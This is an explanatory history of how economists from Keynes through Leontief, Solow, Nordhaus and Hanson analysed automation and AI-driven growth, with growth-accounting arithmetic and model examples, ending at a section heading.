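# Mainstream Economics and Transformative AI: From Automation Fears to Growth Explosions and Catastrophic Risk

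## What economists measure and what transformative AI would change

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Economists have written since at least 1930 about machines that might replace most human work, though there were long stretches when few of them did. They still disagree about how much growth such machines would bring. AI safety researchers, a separate group that came to expect a very different future, study how advanced AI could cause a disaster and how to prevent one.

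Expectations about growth alone vary widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, completed in February 2026, in which the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. That was slightly more optimistic than typical government and private forecasts of 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. Some leaders of AI companies have spoken of 10 to 15% or more. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, compared with a little over seven years at 10% and five years at 15%. Over 25 years, output would grow about 33-fold at 15% a year but less than double at 2.5%.

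### Four measures of an economy

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period, excluding those that firms use up in making others. Economists normally use "growth" to mean growth in real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. US real GDP grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025*.

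Headlines often give quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is easy to misread. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports such a figure for the third quarter of 2026. Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months and would rise by 4.3% if it kept up that pace for a year, but it seldom does. Annualized growth for the last quarter of 2025 was 0.2%, after the Bureau of Economic Analysis had first estimated it at 1.4% and then at 0.7%. One strong quarter is poor evidence that AI has changed the trend.

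Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In US businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP, it rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's quarterly release from August, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), puts the average since 1947 at 2.1% too, although the average between 2007 and 2019 was only 1.5%. Growth in output is roughly growth in productivity plus growth in hours, so a country whose workforce barely grows depends on productivity for nearly all of its economic growth.

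The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, while the rest goes to owners of businesses and other property. It fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. From the Second World War until early this century it had stayed between 60% and 65%, as Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026). The decline began well before current AI systems existed, so the record low does not by itself show that AI is taking income from workers. The figure is also partly an estimate, because the bureau cannot observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is wage and how much profit, so it assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector.

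The labour share matters to the debate about AI because GDP can rise without workers gaining anything. If output doubled while the labour share halved, total pay would not change.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Capital here means machines, buildings, software and other lasting things that firms use to produce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), calculated that US TFP in private business outside farming grew by 0.8% in 2025. Because TFP is a remainder, it reflects better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers and money from weaker firms to stronger ones, as well as the technology that people often use it to measure.

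### Growth accounting

The method that produces the TFP figure is growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into three parts:

growth in output ≈ (labour's weight × growth in labour) + (capital's weight × growth in capital) + growth in TFP

Each weight is that input's share of total costs. In the bureau's figures for 2025, for example, labour input grew by 1.1%, counting both extra hours and a more skilled workforce, and capital input grew by 2.7%. With weights of roughly 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, the two inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points (0.66 + 1.08) of the 2.6% growth in output. That leaves about 0.9 points unexplained, though the bureau, which works from unrounded numbers, puts the remainder at 0.8.

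By the same calculation, reaching 10% growth would require TFP to grow by about 8.3% a year, ten times its 2025 rate, if labour and capital kept growing as they did in 2025. If labour and TFP kept their 2025 pace instead, capital would have to grow by more than 21% a year, about eight times its 2025 rate.

Labour productivity can be broken down in a similar way. In the business sector, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines it for TFP, output per hour rose by 2.2% in 2025. More capital per hour of work contributed 0.9 percentage points, a more skilled workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8, which don't add up exactly because of rounding. Software and research count as capital in these accounts, so when a firm buys an AI program, part of the benefit shows up under capital and only the rest under TFP. Forecasts of AI's effect on TFP alone therefore leave out the effect on GDP of any extra investment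 AI brings about.

Growth accounting describes past growth, and transformative AI would change the terms of its equation. The number of workers grows slowly because people take two decades to raise and train. An AI system that did a person's job would count as capital, which firms can add as fast as they can pay for chips, buildings and electricity. As machines took over more of the work, labour's weight in the equation would shrink and capital's would grow, so slow population growth would limit output less and less. The size of this effect depends on how well machines can substitute for people.

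### Substitution and the Baumol effect

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily one thing replaces another. Suppose the price of margarine halves while the price of butter stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, shoppers buy four times as much margarine for each pack of butter as before, so margarine's share of their spending on the two rises even though it is cheaper. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only about 1.4 times as much, and margarine's share falls. In general, the good that gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending when the elasticity is above one and a shrinking share when it is below one. The elasticity between butter and margarine is probably above one for most people. For cars and tyres it is far below one, because a car needs four tyres however cheap they are.

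*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, made this quantity central to the question about AI. Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Such a fall need not speed up the economy as a whole, because "the economy does not run on bits alone" but also needs labour, energy and materials. If computing can readily replace those other inputs, with an elasticity above one, growth rises and may keep accelerating, sharply and in theory without bound. Nordhaus calls this outcome an economic singularity. If computing cannot readily replace them, further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference.

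The second outcome is closely related to the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take a rising share of spending, which holds back overall growth. Nordhaus illustrates this with an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts, and people initially split their spending equally between them. Total consumption then grows by about 5.5% a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, handicrafts take up almost nine tenths of spending after 50 years and growth falls to about 2%, even though productivity in information still grows by 10% a year. With an elasticity of 2, information takes up nearly all spending and growth rises towards 10%. It cannot go higher, because shifting spending to the faster sector can at most raise the economy's growth to that sector's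 rate. Nordhaus found that growth without bound requires easy substitution in production, not just in consumption.

Something similar happens within a single job or project. A bottleneck task, which some economists call a weak link, stays slow or still needs a person, and so limits total output however fast the other tasks become. If an architect spends half the working week on drawings and half on meetings with clients, software that produces the drawings instantly can at most double the number of houses the architect designs, unless each house also takes less meeting time.

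### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or the computer, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Such technologies have tended to raise growth gradually, over decades, because firms have to reorganise their work around them before they gain much. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave this pattern as one of their reasons for forecasting growth close to its historical trend. The pattern is a reasonable starting point if AI is a technology that people have to learn to use, but it is less reliable if AI could do the inventing and reorganising itself. Much of the disagreement about growth is about whether AI will be able to do this.

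### Transformative AI, explosive growth and existential risk

Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. AGI can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Karger and colleagues set the threshold at systems that outperform the vast majority of current workers, especially in white-collar jobs. AGI might exist for years without transforming the economy if it were expensive to run or if laws kept it out of hospitals, courts and building sites. AI short of AGI could conceivably transform the economy by doing a few things extremely well, such as scientific research.

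Explosive growth means growth far above anything sustained in modern history. Many authors set the threshold at 30% a year, which would double output in under three years, but Karger and colleagues use the phrase for any growth rate significantly above recent trends. The 10 to 15% that some company leaders have mentioned is below the 30% threshold but would still be unprecedented for a rich country. China grew at close to 10% a year for about three decades, largely by adopting methods that richer countries already used, whereas the United States would have to invent its own.

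Catastrophic risk is the chance of a disaster that strikes a large part of humanity or the economy. Existential risk covers only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. The difference can matter a great deal in weighing such risks against the benefits of growth, because economies have recovered from wars and plagues but could not recover from extinction.

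A forecast of growth from AI can be true without a forecast of catastrophe being true, and vice versa. AI could do most of the world's work under reliable human control, with output growing by 15% a year and no disaster. It could also help a small group build a biological weapon while its contribution to GDP was still too small to measure. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists economic growth and safety risks separately among nine "Grand Challenges" for the field.

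More capable AI makes both fast growth and large accidents more plausible, but someone may forecast low growth for reasons that have little bearing on safety. Karger and colleagues point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of AI's capabilities with a forecast of how quickly it will spread through the economy. An economist who expects very capable AI but slow adoption by firms will predict modest growth, yet that slow adoption does not stop a criminal or a hostile government from using the same system. A median forecast also leaves out unlikely events by design. Someone who saw a 5% chance of catastrophe before 2050, and otherwise expected growth of about 2.5%, would still give a median of about 2.5%.

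### Economists and safety researchers

In this history, mainstream economists are those who work in university economics departments and central banks, publish in the discipline's leading journals, or circulate their papers through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American nonprofit whose working papers are often where new results in economics first appear. Because this definition depends on where economists work and publish rather than what they believe, it includes some of those who take explosive growth most seriously. Karger and colleagues used similar criteria when they recruited their panel from the top 100 economics departments, people who had published research on AI and the economy, and speakers at major conferences on the subject.

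Safety researchers work in universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and most of them trained in computer science, mathematics or philosophy. Some work for the company leaders who predict double-digit growth, but the two groups are distinct, and a safety researcher may have no firm view about GDP.

The boundary between economists and safety researchers has blurred. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the NBER both published the survey by Karger and colleagues as a working paper. The money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

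## Economists on full automation, 1930 to 1983

The British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as lectures in 1928 and revised it in 1930, after the Great Depression had begun. The essay popularised the phrase "technological unemployment", which other writers had already used. Keynes meant unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he thought it would pass. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, quote his diagnosis that the economy was suffering from "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes".

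Keynes expected leisure to be the lasting problem. He guessed that living standards in the richer countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that people would then need to work only about fifteen hours a week. Incomes have risen roughly as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less. Almost ninety years later, Nordhaus saw no sign that people had stopped wanting more goods or leisure. The economics blog Conversable Economist traces the mistake to a hidden assumption that people will at some point have enough. Technology also produces new things that people are willing to work for, and few Americans would accept the medical care of 1930 in return for a shorter working week.

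Most economists of the early twentieth century believed that machines displaced workers only temporarily, but the Depression shook that belief. Ewan Clague, a labour economist who later headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics, predicted in 1935 that industry would keep displacing workers faster than it took them back. Edna Lonigan of the US Department of Labor disagreed in 1939, blaming a price system that failed to create new jobs. War production then cut US unemployment to about 1% by 1944. Machines had not become less productive by then, so they can hardly have been the main cause of the Depression's unemployment.

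### The automation debate of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of scientists and social critics sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), quote the memorandum's central claim that cybernation brings almost unlimited productive capacity and needs "progressively less human labor". The signatories argued that wages could then no longer distribute what the economy produced, so they asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and two well-known economists, Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner.

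Heilbroner made the economic case in the magazine *The Public Interest* in 1965. Workers who lost farm jobs had moved to factories and later to offices, but computers were now entering offices too. He wrote that as machines took over more tasks, human labour itself "is gradually rendered redundant" (quoted in Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016, *The race between machines and humans*).

Robert Solow, an MIT economist who had done much to create growth accounting, gave the sceptical answer in the same magazine that year. He argued that if automation were making workers unnecessary unusually quickly, output per hour should have been growing unusually fast, and it was not. He blamed unemployment on too little spending in the economy, which the government could fix with tax cuts and spending of its own.

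In 1966 a national commission that Congress had set up to study automation, and whose members included Solow, took much the same view. It found that output per hour outside farming had grown by about 2.5% a year since the war, compared with 2% before it. The commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It recommended keeping demand high, setting a minimum family income, and providing public jobs for people who could not find other work. By 1966 US unemployment had fallen to 3.8%, from 5.7% in 1963, after a large tax cut.

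Solow and the commission clearly had the stronger argument about the unemployment of the early 1960s. But Heilbroner was also describing where automation would eventually lead, and the strong job market of 1966 could not show what would happen once machines did nearly everything.

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade considered extensive automation but did not predict mass unemployment. Under competition, the wage depends on how much one more worker adds to output. Automation could make output per worker enormous while an extra worker added almost nothing. Everyone might still have a job, but at low pay, and many of the jobs would involve serving the few people who owned the machines. Meade therefore wanted to spread private property much more widely and have the state own part of the country's capital and share out the income from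 it.

### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon was a leading economist and a pioneer of computer science. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he called himself a technological radical and predicted that computers would be able "in our time" to do anything a person can do. Yet he expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity" (quoted in Nordhaus), and he thought workers would receive almost all the gain.

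His reasoning about wages starts from costs. Imagine an economy that makes a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital. Competition keeps the price of the good equal to its cost. If the good itself is the unit of account, then

wage × labour per unit + (1 + profit rate) × capital per unit = 1

Suppose a unit of output takes one hour of labour and half a unit of capital, which production uses up over a year, and the profit rate is 10%. Capital then costs 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for the hour's wage. A new machine halves the labour but needs 0.6 units of capital. At the old wage and profit rate, a unit made with it costs 0.885 (0.225 for labour and 0.66 for capital). Firms adopt the machine, and their competition for workers and capital drives up the wage, the profit rate or both until the cost is back at 1. If the profit rate stays at 10%, the wage rises by half, to 0.68.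 If the wage stays at 0.45, the profit rate rises to 29%.

The wage and the profit rate cannot both fall, because a unit would then cost even less than 0.885 and competition would still be adjusting them. Karl Marx had predicted that capitalism would bring both falling profits and poorer workers, but Simon showed that a cost-saving invention cannot cause both in this kind of economy.

Simon needed further assumptions to conclude that workers would gain. He argued that the number of workers hardly responds to the wage, whereas savers will supply as much capital as firms want at roughly the same rate of return. Because that rate is almost fixed, the benefit of any invention has to go into wages. He also assumed that capital's share of national income would stay nearly constant, which Nordhaus considers a mistake.

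These assumptions fit badly with Simon's own forecast about computers. Suppose a machine needs no labour and turns two thirds of a unit of capital into one unit of output each year. Competition then pushes the profit rate up to 50%. Anyone still producing one unit in the original way uses half a unit of capital, which now takes 0.75 of the output once the 50% profit is included, so the wage falls from 0.45 to 0.25. Simon's theorem still holds, because the profit rate has risen, but workers are much poorer. Growth also speeds up. If owners reinvested half of their 50% return, the stock of machines and their output would grow by 25% a year.

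Nordhaus objects to Simon's point about growth. If computers can do anything people can, productivity should accelerate greatly, and Nordhaus built his own model around this possibility. Simon's two forecasts are compatible only if such computers stay expensive or firms adopt them very slowly. In the same year, the mathematician I. J. Good drew a far more radical conclusion from a similar premise. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Simon was more worried about scarcity, and wrote in a 1966 reply to Heilbroner's review of his book that the economic problems of his generation and the next would come from having too little.

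### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973 for a method of tracing what each industry buys from every other. Between 1979 and 1983, in testimony to Congress, articles and a paper for the National Academy of Engineering, he argued that machines would replace human labour as they had replaced horses.

He began by arguing that a machine can, in principle, replace any worker who performs a task by following specific instructions, in a passage of the 1983 paper quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* (2017). Earlier machines had mostly replaced physical labor. Computers were now taking over mental work, simple tasks first and then harder ones, in services as well as in factories. Services could therefore not be relied on to employ everyone who left manufacturing.

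His next premise was that lower wages would only delay this change. Feeding horses fewer oats could not have stopped tractors from replacing them. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, accepted that a drastic general wage cut would hold up labour-saving technology for a while. But as machines kept improving, the trend would resume, and in many operations even "dirt-cheap labor" could not compete.

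He also doubted that new investment would create enough jobs. He estimated that adding one job required $20,000 of investment in 1979, up from perhaps $10,000 twenty years earlier, and could easily require $50,000 twenty years later. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty workers per shift, which is more than $3 million per job with three shifts a day.

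Finally, workers had stopped taking some of their gains as free time. The average working week in US manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which withdrew a vast amount of labour from the market while pay kept rising, but it was still 41.8 hours in 1977. Leontief concluded that technological unemployment, which workers had taken voluntarily as shorter hours, would become involuntary. He wanted hours to fall again, with public support for family incomes. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he compared labour's future role in production to that of farm horses, which tractors had entirely replaced.

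Leontief also warned that rising output per worker does not prove that workers are becoming more valuable. The "productivity" of farm horses, measured as each year's harvest divided by the number of horses left on farms, soared just as horses were becoming useless. Telephone companies once needed several thousand operators to connect a million long-distance calls, but by 1979 they needed only a few dozen. Calls per operator had therefore risen enormously, and would become infinite when the last operator left.

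The US horse population rose and then fell sharply, although the counts differ. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of US horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, then fell to three million by 1960. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse* (2026), puts the horse population at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. His figure of about three million for 1960 includes only farm horses and mules, so comparing it with the peak somewhat exaggerates the fall.

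The most important part of the horse analogy is that demand for horses rose before it fell. When canals let one horse pull about fifty times as much as it could on a road, some people expected demand for horses to collapse, but cheap transport greatly increased the amount of goods to move. Railways wiped out long-distance coaches, and the number running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone in 1900 could have said that every new technology had eventually created more work for horses.

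The engine was different because it could eventually do almost every job a horse did. Early tractors could plough, but none could work among growing crops until a general-purpose model was introduced in 1924. Even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but they also needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time. In *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode treat the change as farmers replacing old equipment, and find that on this view the shift to tractors was much faster than scholars had thought.

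### Are people different from horses?

Economists still argue about the comparison between humans and horses. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, opens with a section headed "When Do Humans Become Horses?", while Albrecht argues that several steps separate "AI can do what humans do" from "humans become obsolete".

A common reply to Leontief is that human wants are endless, so there will always be more work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject it in this simple form. Demand for transport has grown enormously over the past century, but that did not keep horses in work. Endless wants keep people employed only if people remain the cheapest way to satisfy some of them, so the reply assumes there will always be important work that machines don't do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on wants that only a person can satisfy, such as live theatre, sport, coaching or the welcome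 in a familiar bar. People could keep these jobs even if machines were just as capable, as long as customers still cared who was serving them.

The economist Philip Trammell expects the taste for human-made things to slow the fall in labour's share of income but not to prevent it. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, he points out that enjoying a human performance takes time, which people could spend on the ever better things that machines provide. Being unique also does little to protect a product's share of spending. Coca-Cola Original fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Trammell describes his arguments as being of "varying rigor".

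A different reply is that people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote. Leontief himself made the point about voting. To illustrate ownership, he described a prosperous Iowa farm family who now worked far fewer hours and whose income from machinery more than made up for the smaller value of their labour. Conversable Economist points out that the example leaves out the family's neighbours, most of whom had left farming as agriculture's share of American workers fell from between 25 and 30% to 2 or 3% in about fifty years. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest spreading the income from capital, as Alaska does with its oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. They also cite Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. This reply can hold even if machines are better than people at every job. But it depends on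 machines remaining property and doing what their owners and the law require, and on people keeping their political power after employers stop needing them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that technology creates tasks as well as removing them. They argue that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks. In the late nineteenth century, railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced manual dock workers, but these technologies also created jobs for engineers, conductors and managers. In US data from 1980 to 2007, employment grew about 5% faster over ten years in occupations that began the decade with a share of new job titles ten percentage points higher. The extra growth in occupations with new titles accounts for about half of the 17.5% rise in total employment over the period.

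The economy in their model can also correct itself. When automation pushes wages down, inventing new tasks for people becomes more profitable than automating further. This works only while the relative ease of the two kinds of invention stays the same. If automating tasks becomes permanently easier than creating new ones for people, workers end up worse off. New tasks can also be automated later, as happened when engines took over the work that railways had created for horses at stations. Economists cannot tell from the data on job titles whether automation will become permanently easier, because the data come from decades when no machine could learn a new occupation the way a person does.

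Comparative advantage also supports the more general reassurance that people will always have something useful to do, even if machines are better at everything. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, illustrates this with two growers. Betty can produce 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up half a banana for each carrot she grows, while Adam gives up only a quarter, so Adam should grow carrots. Mokyr and colleagues had offered similar reassurance in 2015, and Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* responded by replacing workers with horses in their sentences. A century ago, one could have said with equal confidence that most horses would still have useful tasks to perform. What mattered for horses was whether their work was worth enough to cover their upkeep. Comparative advantage guarantees that there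 is a best use for Adam's time, but not that his carrots will be worth enough to support him.

Whether wages would fall depends on details both sides tend to leave out, as Trammell shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). In one of his examples, output is (√K + √L)², where K is capital and L is labour, both adjusted for how productive they are. Capital can produce everything by itself, but adding more of it still makes workers somewhat more productive. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2. If capital grows to 100 units, output rises to 121 and the wage to 11, even though labour's share of income drops from 50% to 9%.

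Wages can also collapse. In another of Trammell's examples, capital can either work alone or equip people. As robots improve, owners shift capital from equipping people to robots, and wages fall towards zero unless the technology that helps workers improves quickly too. Farmers did something similar when they replaced horse-drawn equipment with tractors. A shortage of land or other natural resources could also lower wages, because machines would use some of them and leave less for each person to work with. Full automation therefore leads fairly directly to Leontief's conclusion about labour's importance, but his conclusion about wages requires one of these further conditions.

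### Why the worry lost standing

When Leontief published an article on work and income in *Scientific American* in September 1982, US unemployment was above 10%, and it stayed there until the following June. He saw unemployment rising chronically from one business cycle to the next. But much of the unemployment in 1982 came from the high interest rates the Federal Reserve was using to fight inflation, and unemployment fell once the economy recovered. Conversable Economist lists several later periods when the rate was 5.5% or lower. Labour's share of income, a more direct measure of what Leontief was predicting, also stayed within its usual range for about two more decades. Pay did become more unequal, as he had feared, but this came more from a widening gap between workers than from a lack of jobs.

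According to the magazine Commonweal, most economists had dismissed the horse argument from the start, because people can retrain for all kinds of work. They saw in it the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to go round. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report gave the standard explanation that new technology lowers costs and prices, so customers buy more, and producing more takes more labour. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that output cannot grow, but it assumes that growing output will need people. Leontief expected output to grow and doubted that assumption.

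Students seldom encountered the question. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, examined all 19 editions of Paul Samuelson's textbook and 43 more recent textbooks, and found that they leave out technological unemployment when they discuss technology and jobs. But in 153 articles from twelve leading economics journals, they found "a surprising consensus" that technological change may cause unemployment, though few of the articles defined technological unemployment precisely or specified how long it would last.

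## Growth and catastrophe research that left AI out, 1984 to 2015

Growth theory was one of the busiest fields in economics from the mid-1980s, and in the 2000s economists worked out new ways to put a price on global disasters. Both kinds of research could have helped economists predict how very capable machines would affect the economy, but few used them for that. Nordhaus looked back over modern macroeconomics in 2017 and found "much about robots but remarkably little writing on Singularity".

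### Why growth models stay steady

In 1961 the British economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several regularities that a theory of growth should explain. Output per worker had grown at a fairly steady rate for a long time, and workers and owners of capital had each received a fairly stable share of income. Economists came to judge growth models partly by whether they reproduced these facts.

The simplest equation that does so is

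output = technology × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

The equation's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one. Under competition, workers therefore receive two thirds of all income no matter how many machines there are. Output is also zero without workers, so economists can use the equation to study machines that replace people altogether only if they count some of the machines as labour.

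Solow, whose model of the 1950s became the standard one, assumed that technology improved at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. This left out what the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2018) called "the very root of long-run growth" when it explained why Paul Romer had won the Nobel Prize. Romer's answer was that firms do research because they expect to profit from it. But once a model explains where technology comes from, growth need not stay steady. A simple version of the idea is

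growth rate of knowledge = constant × number of researchers × knowledge^(φ − 1)

where φ measures how much existing knowledge helps people to discover more. If φ is above one, each discovery makes the next ones so much easier that growth speeds up even with the same number of researchers. With φ at 1.5 and growth starting at 2% a year, the growth rate doubles each time knowledge quadruples, and knowledge becomes infinite after 100 years.

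In a 1986 paper, Romer described an economy whose growth rate could rise over time, but he assumed a maximum rate at which knowledge could grow. His better-known 1990 model corresponds to φ = 1, so growth is steady when the number of researchers is constant, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

Charles Jones showed in 1995 that this did not fit the evidence. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown about fivefold since 1950, but growth had not risen. Jones concluded that φ was below one, which means knowledge gets harder to expand as it accumulates. Long-run growth then equals the growth rate of the number of researchers divided by (1 − φ). If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, knowledge grows by 2% a year. If their number stops growing, growth gradually fades.

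Nordhaus describes accelerating growth as an occasional "curiosity" in this literature. Economists dismissed it because productivity had not accelerated and because it required research to escape diminishing returns. These were good reasons to reject explosive growth as an account of the twentieth century, but weaker reasons to rule it out in future, because Jones's limit comes from the slow growth in the number of people who can do research. His data could not show what would happen if machines did research too.

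Joseph Zeira's 1998 paper *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* put automation into a growth model. Firms in the model can produce something either with workers or with a machine that saves labour but needs more capital. Suppose a machine costs $40 a day and replaces one worker. A firm that pays its workers $100 a day will buy it, but a firm that pays $10 will not. Countries that are already productive have high wages, so they automate more and pull further ahead. Zeira mainly wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others.

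Nordhaus classes Zeira's model as one with "bounded growth". In a simplified version that economists often use, output per worker grows at the rate of general technological progress divided by the share of tasks that people still do. With progress of 1% a year, growth is 2% when people do half the tasks and 10% when they do a tenth. Growth stays bounded as long as people keep some fixed share of the tasks, but it rises without limit as that share approaches zero. The equation therefore allowed for something close to an economic singularity, although Zeira was studying a different question.

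### Robin Hanson's machine workers

The main exception was Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher. In September 1998, while a health policy fellow at Berkeley, he announced a growth model of machine intelligence on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) wrote that growth "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". He developed the model in a longer paper that later writers usually date to 2001.

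Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation and changes what counts as labour. With his illustrative numbers it is

output = technology × labour^0.25 × other capital^0.5 × ordinary computers^0.02

Labour here means people plus any machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. It excludes ordinary computers, which only help workers. Because the exponents add up to 0.77, doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson chose such strong diminishing returns to keep growth from accelerating forever and to make his estimates conservative.

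At first, a machine that could do a person's job would cost far more than hiring the person. Firms buy only ordinary computers, which make workers more productive, so wages rise along with output per person. But computer prices halve every two years, and eventually machine workers become worth buying. From then on, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages fall about as fast as computer prices and could drop below what a person needs to live on.

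Growth jumps at the same point, because firms can add machine workers as fast as they want them, while the human population grows by only 1.5% a year. Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, and a price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of about 34.7%. His formula gives

- before machine workers: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year
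- after: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year

The top of each fraction adds up the contributions of technology, population and cheaper computers. The bottom accounts for reinvestment, since part of any extra output goes into more capital and computers. Once machines can do people's work, labour's weight of 0.25 applies to rapidly improving computers instead of slow population growth. The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

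Most of the jump depends on computers continuing to get cheaper at that pace. If their price fell by only 5% a year, the same formula would give growth of about 3% before the change and 10% after it. Growth of 10% is much slower than 45%, but it would still be unprecedented for the world economy.

In one of Hanson's more realistic versions, customers want some services only from people, so people keep a fifth of labour's original weight. The economy then doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise along with output. In another version, computers take over one type of job after another, beginning with those where people have the smallest advantage. Each computer still helps the people in the other jobs, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. This is one answer to economists who cited two centuries of rising wages as evidence against Leontief. In one example, computers go from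 doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

Hanson then let technology improve with experience, as Romer's generation of models allowed. Reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 now cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 the model had no steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating. He went back to the version with steady technological progress so that readers would not attribute his results to a peculiar model. In all these versions, people who own a fixed share of the capital, including the machine workers, need not become poor when wages fall.

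Hanson expected readers to object that such growth was too far from historical experience. His second paper responded to that objection. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* treats economic history as a series of eras, including hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate. The economy grew about a hundred times faster in each new era than in the one before. A 1998 version projected these trends forward, with a median forecast that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. A 2000 revision suggested that output in the next era might double within days.

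That median date has passed without any such change, although Hanson had warned of large uncertainties. Two past transitions are a very weak basis for dating a third, and estimates of prehistoric output are largely guesswork. The pattern does show that growth rates have changed enormously before, which a model fitted to the twentieth century cannot show.

Both papers appeared on Hanson's university web page and circulated as working papers, but there is little sign that growth theorists used them. When Nordhaus reviewed earlier economic writing on the subject, he discussed Simon, Romer and Zeira but not Hanson. The work did have some readers. A writer for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, credits Hanson with much of what he knows about the economics of human-level AI, a field he used to work in.

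*Economic growth under transformative AI*, a later survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, points out that most early models of a technological singularity did not explain how AI would fit into standard economic models. But Hanson had built his almost entirely from standard parts, so its method was not an obvious obstacle for economists. The subject may have put them off. As late as 2017, Nordhaus warned economists that his summary of the case for superintelligent machines was "likely to resemble science fiction".

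### The dismal theorem

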